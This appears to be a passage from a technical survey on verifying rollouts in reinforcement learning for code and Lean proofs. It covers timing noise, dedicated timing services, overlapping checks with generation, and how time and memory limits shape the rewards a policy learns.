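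Reducing measurement error can also take a lot of compute here. Part of the error comes from the limited number of held-out examples. For a model with 80% accuracy tested on 1,000 examples, this part is typically about 1.3 percentage points. Adding examples reduces it with little extra compute, because predicting takes much less than training. But a model's quality also depends on random choices during training, such as the order of the data, and the verifier has to train the model again to average those out.

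### How many timings a comparison needs

Suppose one program is 5% faster than another, and each timing has a random error of 10%. A verifier that times each program once puts them in the right order 64% of the time. Averaging 16 timings of each program raises this to 92%, but takes 16 times as much machine time.

As with reruns of failed tests, averaging helps only if the errors are independent. They may not be, because another job can slow the server during all 16 timings of a program. To avoid this, the program needs its own processor cores, which rules out the dense packing that makes ordinary sandboxes cheap.

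### Tests that are too short

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Meta to train models to write fast Python programs for programming contests. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could hide the difference between a fast program and a slow one.

The team had a language model write programs that generate new test inputs, and kept the tests on which correct human solutions agreed. Some of these tests check correctness, and others use large inputs to measure speed. The table shows the running times of human solutions on the final 1,000 training problems.

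| Tests | Average | Slowest 5% take at least | Share over 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.088 s | 0.145 s | 0.4% |
| New correctness tests | 0.137 s | 0.407 s | 1.5% |
| Speed tests | 0.334 s | 1.296 s | 6.9% |

When selecting new tests, the team allowed more timeouts in speed tests than in correctness tests. A correctness test was a candidate for removal if more than 20% of the correct human solutions timed out, because its input was probably too large for a fair check. The limit for speed tests was 90%, because a test on which some correct solutions time out separates fast solutions from slow ones.

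Besides running longer, a problem's tests need to vary in running time, because otherwise a ranking of programs by speed mostly reflects noise. Chambon and colleagues kept a problem only if the middle half of its speed-test times spanned at least 30% of the median. About 48% of problems met this condition with the speed tests, but at most 4% did with any of the original test sets. Of 12,275 problems, 2,723 remained after cleaning, and 1,302 of those also had enough variation in time.

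After 5,000 steps with a reward based on speed rank, a policy trained on the selected problems wrote a correct program fast enough to rank in the top 30% of human solutions 16.1% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a policy trained on problems that had failed the condition.

### Timing programs on the training machines

The team first ran the programs in sandboxes on the training workers, the machines that also generate rollouts. To test this setup, they timed the same unchanged programs repeatedly and ranked each run by speed against a fixed set of human solutions. Across 23 problems, a program's best and worst ranks were on average 41.2 percentage points apart.

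This figure is the gap between the highest and lowest of about 18 runs per problem. The standard deviation was 11 points, so two randomly chosen runs would typically differ by about 12 points, which is still enough to move many programs across a threshold such as the fastest 30%.

Other work on the machine made timing harder. Of 724 timing jobs, 294 failed to finish without added load, and 531 failed with added background work equal to the machine's full processor capacity.

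The errors also could not be corrected afterwards. Chambon and colleagues compared 36,660 local times with times for the same programs and tests on a separate service. All four kinds of formula they tried for converting one into the other predicted worse than guessing the average.

In actual training, all seven runs that executed speed tests on the training machines failed. They completed between 160 and 1,620 of the planned 5,000 steps before they ran out of memory and used up their restarts. Running fewer rollouts at once might have prevented some of the crashes, but these runs were already four to eight times slower than those that used the service.

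### A separate service for timing

The service runs on its own CPU machines and gives each sandbox dedicated cores, 1 GB of memory and at most ten seconds per test. When the team repeated measurements, ranks moved by about three percentage points. Strong and weak solutions differed by 47 points on average, so this variation is small enough for ranking.

Even the service changes speed over time, as its load varies and its software is updated. The human solutions had been timed earlier, and comparing their stored times with new ones showed a fixed shift of about 53 milliseconds, or 60% of the average time for an original test. The team corrects the stored times by rescaling them and adjusting for the shift. This raised the rank correlation between stored and new measurements from 0.54 to 0.96.

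Sometimes the service returns no usable result. The system then tries the service again, and if that keeps failing, it may run the test on a training machine. What it does with a local pass depends on the kind of test:

- For a correctness test, it accepts the pass but ignores the running time.
- For a speed test, it records a timeout of ten seconds, even if the program finished quickly.

The system can't use local times because programs often run much faster on the training machines than on the service. With a limit of 0.1 seconds per test, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.1% of problems when its programs ran locally, but only 0.3% when they ran on the service. If local times counted, a program that overloaded the service could earn a better speed score than one that ran there normally.

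Recording a timeout is safe for speed tests because, in the main experiments, a timeout on a speed test lowers the program's rank but doesn't mark it incorrect. A timeout on a correctness test would fail the program. If a problem has 150 correctness tests and the service fails on 0.1% of them, about 14% of correct programs would need at least one local run. Recording timeouts instead would reject all of these programs.

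The system can skip local runs once the service has found a definite error, such as a wrong output, because the program will fail anyway. If the service has found only timeouts, local runs may continue, since they could still reveal a wrong output. After the first 1,000 steps, local runs were rare, at 0.1 to 0.2% on average.

### Turning time into a reward

The most successful reward uses ranks instead of seconds. For each speed test, the system ranks the program's time among those of the human solutions, then averages these ranks over all the tests. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every correctness test and its average rank is in the fastest 30%. Otherwise it gets −1.

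The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B wrote a qualifying program on the first attempt after 10,000 steps, on 302 problems held out from training.

| Reward in training | Correct | Correct and in fastest 50% | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness, all tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Running time, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
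| Running time, speed tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Rank in fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Directly rewarding short running times on the original tests achieved almost nothing. Doing so on the speed tests helped a little, but fewer programs were correct. The rank reward doubled the share of programs in the fastest 30% compared with a correctness reward on the same tests, and the share of correct programs hardly changed. Repeated training runs typically stay within about 1.4 points of their average, so the gain in speed is unlikely to be due to chance.

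Grading correct programs by rank worked less well than giving them one of two reward levels. With graded rewards, 24.3% of programs were correct and in the fastest half, compared with 29.8% with two levels. Chambon and colleagues believe that coarse levels filter out timing noise. A threshold also strengthens the incentive to reach the top 30%, so noise may be only part of the explanation.

Correctness has to remain a condition for the full reward. When the team simply added a speed reward to a correctness reward, the share of correct programs fell to 35.8%, because fast but wrong programs earned partial credit. When it rewarded speed alone, the policy stopped writing correct programs.

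The team also changed GRPO to subtract only the group's mean, because dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny timing difference between equally good programs into a large advantage. The team discards rollouts more than 30 steps old as well, partly because the service may have changed speed since it timed them. This raised scores by about 5%.

The method also worked on CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta. The share of programs that were correct and in the fastest half rose from 30.7% to 50.4%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems, the trained model's typical correct program was faster than that of the model trained only for correctness in 83% of comparisons. But it solved slightly fewer problems (53.9% instead of 56.4%), and most of the loss was on hard ones.

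Many of the improvements were simple. Another language model compared the fastest programs from the two versions of CWM and classified 174 pairs. In 47% of pairs, it attributed the speed-trained model's improvement to faster reading and writing of data, in 34% to other small savings, and in 13% to a method whose running time grows more slowly with the size of the input.

### The price of precise timing

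The new tests add a lot of processor time. For programs as fast as the human solutions, running all the original tests takes about 9 core-seconds per program on average, and running all three kinds takes about 66. Training the 7-billion-parameter model used roughly 480,000 rollouts. If every program ran every test at this speed, using all three kinds instead of only the original tests would raise the total from about 1,300 core-hours to 8,700. Programs that fail early would reduce both totals.

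Training time rose much less, because the service runs tests in parallel and training is asynchronous. Adding the speed tests lengthened training by about 25%, and switching from a correctness reward to the rank reward changed it by at most another 5%. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about a day on 64 H100 GPUs.

Chambon and colleagues also compared the rewards at equal training time by stopping the rank-trained run after 7,000 steps instead of 10,000. The resulting policy wrote about as many correct programs as one trained with the original tests, and 17.6% of its programs were both correct and in the fastest 30%, compared with 7.7% for the other policy.

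## Overlapping verification with generation

The speed tests of Chambon and colleagues used far more processor time than they added to training time, because most ran while the GPUs were doing other work. A training system can overlap any verifier with GPU work in this way, which changes when each check runs but not its verdict.

### One batch on three schedules

Suppose a batch has 512 rollouts in 64 groups of eight. The generator takes 300 seconds to write them, and they finish at an even rate. 64 workers run the checks, which take 15 seconds each. The update takes 100 seconds on separate GPUs.

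In the simplest schedule, checking starts only after the whole batch has been generated. Generation ends at 300 seconds. The workers then check the rollouts in eight rounds of 15 seconds, which adds the full 120 seconds to the step, and the update runs from 420 to 520 seconds.

If each check starts as soon as its rollout ends, about 26 workers are busy at any time during generation. The last rollout ends at 300 seconds and its check ends at 315, so checking adds only 15 seconds to the step. The update ends at 415 seconds.

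In fully asynchronous training, the generator also starts new rollouts without waiting for the update. It still needs 300 seconds per batch, but the workers and the trainer process earlier rollouts while it runs. The trainer therefore completes an update every 300 seconds, and verification adds no time to that interval.

| Schedule | Exposed verification | Time per step | Total worker time |
|---|---|---|---|
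| All checks after generation | 120 s | 520 s | 7,680 s |
| Each check when its rollout ends | 15 s | 415 s | 7,680 s |
| Fully asynchronous | 0 s | 300 s | 7,680 s |

Now suppose one check takes 180 seconds, and each check starts when its rollout ends. The long check causes no delay if its rollout finishes in the first two minutes, but it adds the full 180 seconds if its rollout finishes last. In asynchronous training, it delays only the other seven rollouts in its group.

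### Scoring each rollout as it finishes

*RollPacker* sends each finished response to the reward workers while the GPUs generate the rest. This was 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 times as fast as scoring the whole batch afterwards for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, respectively. The smallest model gained most because its responses had the lowest length limit, so scoring took a larger share of each step. If the whole gain came from overlapping scoring with generation, scoring must have taken at least 32% of a step without overlap for the smallest model and 15% for the largest.

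These shares are higher than the 5 to 13% measured in veRL, partly because *RollPacker* also shortens generation. In most steps, it starts 25% more prompts and 25% more responses per prompt than it needs, and keeps the first to finish. It moves the unfinished prompts to a later step reserved for long responses. In training on code, this raised scoring's share of the time from 13% to nearly 22%.

Part of the problem was that about 5% of programs reached the fixed limit of 30 seconds per test. *RollPacker* therefore limits each test to 1.5 times the longest time any correct response has taken on it so far, with a minimum of 2 seconds and a maximum of 30. This made generation and scoring together 1.6 times as fast in a coding run. Unlike overlapping, it can change verdicts. If the slowest correct program so far took four seconds, the limit is six, and a correct program that needs seven fails.

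With all its improvements, *RollPacker* trained 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as veRL and reached nearly the same validation scores. Adding the reward scheduler raised the speed-up from 1.30 to 2.01 for the smallest model, but only from 2.21 to 2.48 for the largest. These figures include savings from sharing GPUs with a model that judges some of the answers.

The update can start early too, without using older weights. *RollPacker* computes each finished group's contribution while other rollouts are still running, and changes the weights only after the last rollout finishes. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) proves that the order makes no difference, because the update is a sum over the whole batch. But GRPO can't use a group until it has all eight verdicts. If the rollouts in the example finish in random order, half of the groups are still incomplete after 275 of the 300 seconds. In *RollPacker*,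 starting the update early made training only 1 to 10% faster.

### Letting checks wait to save processors

A check whose rollout ends early doesn't have to start at once. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a reward service from Peking University and ByteDance, uses this slack to manage with fewer machines. The earliest time at which a batch can be complete is

max(time a rollout ends + time its check takes)

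over all its rollouts. Only the rollout that sets this maximum needs a worker immediately. The others can queue, as long as their checks finish before that time.

Zhu and colleagues studied a run that trained a model to write CUDA programs, with 2,048 rollouts per step. Compiling a program for a normal check took about 50 seconds on four CPU cores, and running it took a few seconds on an otherwise idle GPU. For about half of each step, no rollouts arrived for checking, but at peak more than 180 arrived within ten seconds. A service with enough workers for the peak would therefore leave most of them idle.

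*DistRS* simulates the next batch using the arrival times and check durations of the previous one, and looks for the smallest number of workers that would finish on time. The main risk is a program that never stops. Compiling was limited to 120 seconds and running to 60, so any queued check might take three minutes. *DistRS* adds workers whenever a queued check could delay the batch by running to its limits. In a test with one training run, this reduced the average delay per batch from 14.3 seconds to 2.1.

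When six runs shared the service, it used about a quarter of the GPU time and half of the CPU time that separate services without queues would have used. The average delay was 0.62 seconds, in steps lasting more than 600 seconds. However, all six runs replayed the same recorded workload with different starting times. A mixture of real tasks might be harder to predict.

### Assigning processor cores to each command

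Checks can start promptly only if processor cores are free, and agents' sandboxes often reserve cores that they aren't using. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *ARL-Tangram* that agents in a coding workload at Xiaomi used their sandboxes for only 47% of each rollout on average. Their system gives a sandbox its cores when a command starts and takes them back when the command ends. The sandbox keeps its memory, so the next command can continue from the same state.

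The system also splits the final tests across 1 to 32 cores, depending on how many are free. Always using four cores doubled the average time for commands and tests when the batch was small, because many cores stood idle. Always using 16 tripled it when the batch was large, because checks had to queue.

Xiao and colleagues compared *ARL-Tangram* with a Kubernetes setup that reserved half a core for each sandbox and let it use up to four. With 1,280 rollouts per step, the average time for commands and tests fell by a factor of 4.3. Commands during rollouts became 9.0 times as fast, mostly because they spent less time in queues, and final checks 2.8 times as fast. The whole training step became only 1.4 times as fast, because it also includes generation and the update. The paper also reports savings of up to 71.2% in outside resources, measured on GPUs running reward models, not on CPU cores.

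The gain for sandboxes depends on having plenty of memory. Xiaomi's servers had about 9 GB per core. On the Amazon servers described earlier, which have 2 GiB per core, freeing cores would make room for few additional sandboxes. Running tests in parallel could also change some verdicts, because tests that share files or rely on a fixed order may fail.

### Letting the generator run ahead

*MOLT* (2026), a framework for training agents, sends each group to the trainer as soon as it is complete. Slow tools and checks can still delay many groups. If 5% of checks are slow, independently of one another, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one slow check.

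The time saved can be larger than in Du and colleagues' coding runs. *BRACE* (2026) measured 219 seconds per step with asynchronous training and 546 with synchronous, for an agent that answers questions by searching documents. Most of this gain probably comes from overlapping long responses and searches with training, so it isn't a measure of verification alone. The trainer can still be idle during asynchronous training. In three of the runs that Chen and colleagues describe, it was idle 30%, 60% and 74% of the time, mainly because generation was too slow.

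Overlapping verification with generation can make rollouts staler. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* finds that allowing older rollouts slows early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight versions, the largest tested. A check makes a rollout staler only if an update happens while the check is running. In the example, updates are 300 seconds apart, so a 15-second check adds one version about 5% of the time. A ten-minute check adds two versions every time.

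Sandboxes can become stale as well. Some systems pause slow rollouts and resume them after a policy update, so the new policy has to continue from files that an older policy edited, perhaps differently than the new one would have. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs.

### When quick tasks crowd out slow ones

Asynchronous training can also change which tasks the policy learns from. Suppose half of the tasks take two minutes, including the check, and half take 20. The generator starts 512 of each and replaces every finished rollout with a random new task. After two minutes, all 512 quick rollouts are complete and make up the first batch, which contains no slow tasks. The second batch contains almost none, because the first slow rollouts finish only after 20 minutes.

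This bias fades if the trainer eventually uses every rollout, because the generator starts equal numbers of both kinds, but it becomes permanent if the system cancels slow rollouts or discards them as too stale.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that training became unstable when the trainer took whichever rollouts finished first, because short and easy tasks dominated the early batches and hard ones collected in later batches. Using rollouts in the order they started would prevent this, but the trainer would then have to wait for slow rollouts, and MiniMax reports completion times from seconds to hours. Its compromise lets the trainer take any finished rollout within a window that covers 30% of the queue. In a queue of 1,000, the trainer can use rollout 300 before rollout 1, but it can't use rollout 301 until it has used rollout 1.

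Other developers control the mixture directly:

- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, which gives long ones time to finish.
- *Maco-RL* (2026) puts a fixed number of rollouts from each type of task into every batch. Training stayed stable with these mixed batches, but rewards collapsed when batches alternated between tasks.
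- *MintAct* (2026), which trains agents to operate software, sets a quota for each domain and uses it to decide whether to keep or discard a group.
- *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a limit on how many rollouts from each dataset can run at once.

With limits of the last kind, a dataset's long-run share of the training data is proportional to

rollouts in progress / average duration

In the example, slow tasks would need ten times as many places as quick ones to supply half of the data.

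Quotas don't correct the bias towards quick attempts within one type of task, because those may still arrive first. The same bias can arise within a GRPO group. In its ordinary steps, *RollPacker* keeps the first eight of ten responses to a prompt, so the slowest two never reach the trainer. Its validation scores suggest that this did little harm, at least on its mixture of mathematics, code and questions.

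*T1* (2026), which trains agents on command-line tasks, is one of the few papers to report how many rollouts are lost this way. In one step, the system cancelled 48 of 561 rollouts, or 9%, because the batch was already full. Shuffling the starting order does not remove the bias, because slow tasks are still more likely to be unfinished when the batch fills. *T1* keeps this method because it saves time, and leaves open how it affects long tasks. The effect could be larger in one run by Chen and colleagues, which discarded 60% of the rollouts it started.

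### Work and delays that remain

Overlap doesn't reduce the total processor work. If all 2,048 programs in a step of Zhu and colleagues' CUDA run reach the compiler and each takes 50 seconds on four cores, compiling them takes about 114 core-hours. Finishing this within a 600-second step requires at least 683 cores running the whole time. *DistRS* already uses little more GPU time than the checks need, so better scheduling could save hardly any more.

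Verification work can also grow during training. As the policy in the CUDA run improved, more of its programs compiled and ran, so each step used more CPU and GPU time. Zhu and colleagues report that for tasks that rely more heavily on CPUs, verification can occupy hundreds of thousands of CPUs and cost about as much as training.

Very long checks can delay even asynchronous training, because rollouts waiting for a check to finish count toward the limit on rollouts in progress. *VenusRL* puts this limit at roughly the batch size times (staleness limit + 1). With batches of 512 and a staleness limit of one version, that is 1,024 rollouts. At the rate in the example, 15-second checks would occupy about 26 of these places, but ten-minute checks would fill all 1,024 and force the generator to stop.

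Splitting a check across more cores speeds up independent tests but does little for a small simulation. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026) proposes updating the policy with a quick score, then correcting the update once the slower check finishes. Its simulations use small artificial decision problems, so they provide little evidence that the method would work for language models.

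## Time and memory limits as part of the reward

Some checks would never end on their own, so every verifier needs a time limit, even when checks overlap with other work. Most also limit memory, because a program that fills a server's memory can crash other checks running there. A check that reaches either limit usually counts as a failure. Lower limits make verification faster, but they also change what the policy learns.

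### What the policy learns from a limit

Training with a pass-or-fail reward and no time limit makes correct results more likely. Adding a limit of T seconds makes training favour correct results that the verifier can confirm within T seconds on the machine it runs on.

Suppose the policy can solve a type of problem in two ways. A slow method is right 80% of the time, but half of its correct programs time out, so it gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A fast method is right only 50% of the time but always finishes, so it gets 0.5. Training therefore moves the policy towards the method that is wrong more often. The slow method would get a higher reward only if more than 62.5% of its correct programs finished within the limit.

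Timeouts also change the advantages within a GRPO group. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, but two of those four time out. The verifier records two passes and six failures, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage of the two slow but correct rollouts falls from +1 to −0.58, the same as for the wrong ones. The advantage of the two fast correct rollouts rises from +1 to +1.73.

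Under a pass-rate reward, a program that times out on one test in 100 gets 0.99, instead of the 0 it would get if it had to pass every test. This can favour brute force. In an example from Li, Liu and colleagues, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. A program that multiplies everything into an enormous integer and then divides passes 84% of the tests before it times out, so it gets a higher reward than a more promising program with a logical error.

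### Lean proofs with limits of 60 and 13 seconds

Milikic and colleagues trained their Lean prover twice from the same model on the same problems, once with a limit of 60 seconds per proof and once with 13 seconds. The shorter limit cut scoring time from about 420 seconds per step to 90, and the whole run from about 50 hours to 34.

They then tested both provers on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 180 seconds per proof. In the table, pass@1 is the share of problems a prover solves in one attempt, and pass@32 is the share it solves at least once in 32 attempts.

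| Prover | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Trained with a 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Trained with a 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% |

The shorter limit lowered pass@1 by 2.6 points, or 30% of the gain from training. Both provers had 180 seconds per proof in the test, so the difference comes mainly from what they learned. Each limit had only one training run, so part of the gap could be chance. But two other runs in the same paper that differed only in random seed finished half a point apart, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

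Pass@32 fell in both runs, and fell further with the shorter limit. GRPO can make a policy more reliable on problems it already solves while making its attempts more alike. A short limit may reduce variety further by withholding reward from slow kinds of proof, which could be the only ones that work on some problems.

Both provers trained for the same number of steps, but not for the same amount of time. In 50 hours, the run with the 13-second limit could have completed about 80 steps beyond its 170. Further training might have closed the gap in pass@1, though pass@32 could have kept falling.

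Milikic and colleagues also checked how many correct proofs the 60-second limit rejects. Of 24,576 training rollouts, 870 timed out. With a 600-second limit, Lean finished checking 797 of these and accepted 463 (58.1%). It had accepted 63.9% of the proofs that finished within 60 seconds, so a timeout in this run was only weak evidence that a proof was wrong.

The 463 proofs are about 3% of all the valid proofs in the sample, or 19 per training step. The 13-second limit must reject more valid proofs. Only about 36 proofs per step reach the 60-second limit, so the 64 workers could recheck them all at once to recover the valid ones. But some rechecks would run for the full 600 seconds, which could lengthen a synchronous step from 1,050 seconds to 1,650.

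Short limits are not unusual in this field. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used a 15-second limit in all its GRPO-style runs. It compared different rewards under the same limit, so its results don't show how much the limit itself affected learning.

### One label for several faults

With programs, a timeout is harder to interpret. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) reran contest programs that had timed out and gave them 100 times as long. The programs came from 18 policies, of which six worked by reasoning alone, six used a Python tool and six worked in a terminal. The team had trained the six policies in each group on different sets of tests. The table shows the range across all 18 policies.

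| Result with 100 times the original limit | Share of timed-out programs |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 16 to 40% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 1 to 11% |
| Ran out of memory | 5 to 14% |
| Still timed out | 42 to 68% |
| Other error | 1 to 8% |

Many programs still timed out because brute-force methods slow down quickly as the input grows. A program that compares every pair of 200,000 items needs about 20 billion comparisons. At ten million comparisons per second, that takes 2,000 seconds, which is too long even if the limit is raised from 10 seconds to 1,000.

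For most of the remaining programs, Zheng and colleagues asked a language model whether the code was logically correct but too slow. Combining its answers with the reruns, they attribute 5 to 32% of the original failures to incorrect logic. This estimate is less certain than the rerun results, because a model can misjudge code that nobody has run to the end.

The programs that ran out of memory would have failed no matter how long they ran. Their original label depended on which limit they reached first. For example, if a program uses another 0.5 GB of memory every second and the time limit is 10 seconds, it times out with 8 GB available but runs out of memory after two seconds with 1 GB.

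This matters if the training system treats the two failures differently. A system that scores timeouts as zero but drops crashed rollouts would penalize this program on a server with 8 GB per sandbox and ignore it on one with 1 GB. A strict time limit can also push the policy towards programs that store many intermediate results, while a strict memory limit can push it towards programs that recompute them.

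### Fewer slow programs, more wrong ones

Zheng and colleagues' main experiment shows how pressure for speed changes a policy. They trained separate policies on contest problems, using either all the tests or only those with inputs below a certain length. That limit ranged from 100 characters to a million. Slow programs can pass tests with small inputs, so training on those tests resembles training with a generous time limit. The team then evaluated every policy on the full LiveCodeBench tests.

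The table shows results on hard problems for a 32-billion-parameter policy that reasons without tools, averaged over three training runs.

| Tests used in training | Exceeded time or memory | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs below 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% |

The stricter tests halved the number of programs that exceeded the limits but increased the number that were wrong. Across the whole benchmark, the policy trained on small tests solved 61.7% of problems and the one trained on all tests solved 61.6%. On hard problems, the pressure for speed seems to have made the policy choose faster algorithms that it could not always implement correctly.

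Results on individual problems support this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that on problems where a policy trained on the smallest tests exceeded the limits, a policy trained on all tests gave a wrong answer or crashed 43.7% of the time.

One of these problems asks where horizontal bars come to rest when they fall through a grid. The policy trained on the smallest tests solved it in all five attempts, while the policy trained on all tests gave wrong answers in all five. In one successful attempt, the policy first tried to compute the final positions in a single pass. When the output was wrong, it switched to simulating the fall row by row.

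The trade-off appears only on problems near the limit of what a policy can solve. It appeared on hard problems for the 32-billion-parameter model, but already on medium ones for a 7-billion-parameter model. Stricter limits should therefore reduce correctness only slightly on problems that a policy solves easily.

Input size matters more than the number of tests. CodeContests has more tests than CodeContestsPlus, the set used in the main experiment, but few of its tests have large inputs. After training on CodeContests, programs exceeded the limits in 28.9% of attempts at hard problems, compared with 15.8% after training on CodeContestsPlus.

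Input size can also matter more than the time limit. If a program's running time grows with the square of its input length, an input 10 times as long takes 100 times as long to process, while tripling the time limit allows inputs only 1.7 times as long. Zheng and colleagues varied input size and not the limit, so their policies probably faced larger changes in the pressure to write fast code than a developer would cause by raising a limit from 10 seconds to 30.

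The team also tried partial credit, with a higher reward for passing tests with larger inputs. This didn't remove the trade-off, as the resulting policies produced about the same mixture of slow and wrong programs as policies trained with a pass-or-fail reward.

A developer can also adjust the balance after training by combining the weights of a policy trained on small tests (loose) with those of one trained on all tests (strict):

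new weights = strict + s × (strict − loose)

Setting s to 0 gives the strict policy, and −1 gives the loose one. Values above 0 go beyond the strict policy towards faster programs. With s = 1, the new policy's correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict policy's on 141 problems that both solved. In the tool-use experiment, the overall share of solved problems stayed nearly the same up to about s = 0.5. At more extreme values, the policy increasingly ran out of tokens before it produced a usable program.

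This method requires two training runs, and each run of the 32-billion-parameter model without tools took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs. The method is useful mainly when a developer wants several versions of a policy or doesn't know beforehand how much speed matters.

### Setting the limit and scoring timeouts

Pressure for speed is useful when speed is part of the task, as in programming contests or writing GPU kernels. A proof is equally valid whether Lean takes five seconds or five minutes to check it, so a time limit on proof checking mainly saves computing time. Developers can loosen the limit, change the reward for a timeout or include running time in the reward directly. The table applies four such options to the earlier example, in which half of the slow method's correct programs time out.

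| Method | Formula | Method it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Limit scaled to a reference solution | limit = 3 × reference time, but at least 10 s and at most 30 s | Depends on the reference |
| Drop timed-out rollouts | average reward over finished checks only | Slow: 0.67 against 0.5 |
| Separate penalty c | reward − c after a timeout | Fast: 0.4 − 0.4c against 0.5 |
| Reward per unit of time | reward − ρ × time | Depends on the running times |

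The figures are based on the assumption that all of the slow method's wrong programs finish within the limit. Here ρ is the reward the policy could earn per second elsewhere.

#### Limits based on known solutions

Li, Liu and colleagues set the time limit for each problem to three times the running time of a reference solution known to be correct, within the bounds in the table. If the reference takes 5 seconds, the limit is 15 seconds. If it takes 20 seconds, the limit is capped at 30, so a correct program that takes 1.6 times as long as the reference fails. Problems without a reference get 10 seconds.

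The 10-second minimum applies when the reference solution takes less than 3.3 seconds. In Chambon and colleagues' original data, human solutions to contest problems averaged only 0.088 seconds per test. For problems like those, the limit would be over 100 times the typical running time, so it would stop endless loops but do little to constrain ordinary programs.

If the reference solution uses a much faster algorithm than the policy can implement, a limit of three times the reference's running time may still reject every correct program the policy writes. A limit based on the policy's own programs avoids this, but it can reject better methods that the policy has not yet tried. For example, *RollPacker* sets the limit at 1.5 times the slowest correct run so far. A correct program that needs longer fails and does not raise the limit, so the limit can grow only in small steps.

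#### Dropping or penalizing timeouts

In the group of eight where two correct rollouts time out, dropping those two gives the remaining correct rollouts an advantage of +1.41 and the wrong ones −0.71. The policy gets neither a penalty nor credit for the slow but correct work that was dropped, so it learns about slow methods only from rollouts that finish in time.

A more serious drawback of dropping programs that time out is that a wrong program then gets a negative advantage only if it finishes. On problems it can't solve, the policy could therefore learn to write programs that don't finish, which would also take up verifier time.

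With a separate penalty, a developer can penalize timeouts more heavily than ordinary failures. Milikic and colleagues' settings include a penalty of 0.02 for a verification timeout. If the training system subtracts it from a reward of zero, the difference in the example group is small, with an advantage of −0.61 for timed-out rollouts and −0.56 for wrong ones.

The same penalty has a much larger effect in a group without any passes. Suppose Lean rejects seven proofs and the eighth times out, so the rewards are seven zeros and one −0.02. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the timed-out proof gets an advantage of −2.65 and each rejected proof gets +0.38. A penalty of 0.5 would give the same advantages. With either penalty, the policy would learn to prefer proofs that Lean has rejected over one that might be valid.

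Giving timeouts a positive reward would cause the opposite problem. A reward of 0.58 would match the share of valid proofs in Milikic and colleagues' audit, but the policy could earn it by submitting any proof that never finishes checking.

#### Reward per unit of time

Tian and Yang include running time in the reward without a fixed limit. Their objective is the long-run reward rate, which is the total reward divided by the total time. For each script, the policy learns from

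r − ρt

where r is the script's score, t is its running time and ρ is an estimate of the best achievable reward per second. The subtraction charges the script for the reward that the same time could have earned elsewhere.

The system doesn't know ρ in advance, so it starts from zero and improves the estimate using earlier scripts. Suppose a slow method earns an average of 0.8 and takes 60 seconds, while a fast one earns 0.5 and takes 10 seconds:

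1. With ρ = 0, time costs nothing and the slow method looks better. It earns 0.8 / 60 = 0.013 per second, which becomes the new ρ.
2. The slow method now scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the fast one scores 0.5 − 0.13 = 0.37. The fast method earns 0.05 per second, so ρ rises to 0.05.
3. The fast method now scores 0 and the slow one scores 0.8 − 3 = −2.2. No method beats the current estimate, so the search ends.

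Tian and Yang prove that this procedure reaches the best rate in a finite number of rounds if each estimate is exact. The proof covers a simplified setting in which each choice is independent of earlier ones. In practice, they estimate ρ from the best scripts in the system's records and update the policy with PPO, an older method related to GRPO.

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning under the same time budget, they report an average improvement of 19.2% across 20 of 22 machine-learning tasks, and 85.7% on the task of speeding up language-model training. If the 19.2% leaves out the other two tasks, the average over all 22 could be smaller.

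Counting the time to write each script as well as the time to run it can reverse the result. If writing takes another 300 seconds, the slow method in the example earns 0.8 / 360 = 0.0022 per second and the fast one earns 0.5 / 310 = 0.0016. The slow method now has the higher rate because the 50-second difference in running time is small compared with the total.

A high reward rate is most useful for an agent that can make many attempts and keep the best result. In the example, the fast method can run six times in the minute the slow method takes to run once. If each score is the probability of a correct result and the attempts are independent, at least one of the six succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 80% for the slow method. But the agent needs a verifier after training to identify the correct result, and if it has to submit its first answer unchecked, the slow method is better.

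### How load changes the limit

A limit in seconds becomes stricter when the server is busy. With the 45% slowdown that DeepSeek measured on a half-loaded server, a proof that takes more than about 41 seconds on an idle machine would exceed a 60-second limit and fail.

When many slow proofs in a batch compete for the same cores, more of them reach the time limit. Two identical proofs in the same GRPO group can therefore get different verdicts if Lean checks them at different times.

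Running the check on a different machine can have a larger effect. Chambon and colleagues' timing service ran programs much more slowly than the training machines, so under a tight time limit, the policy's objective would have been very different on the two.

Limiting processor time instead of elapsed time removes much of this variation, because time spent waiting for a core no longer counts. Processes can still slow each other down by competing for memory access. A program that sleeps uses almost no processor time, so the system also needs a generous limit on elapsed time.

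Lean can measure work in heartbeats, which are based on how often it allocates small pieces of memory. The heartbeat count depends much less on server load than elapsed time does. Milikic and colleagues allowed 800,000 heartbeats and set a limit of 180 seconds per command when they labelled proofs for their benchmark. Some slow operations allocate little memory, so a heartbeat limit can't completely replace a time limit.

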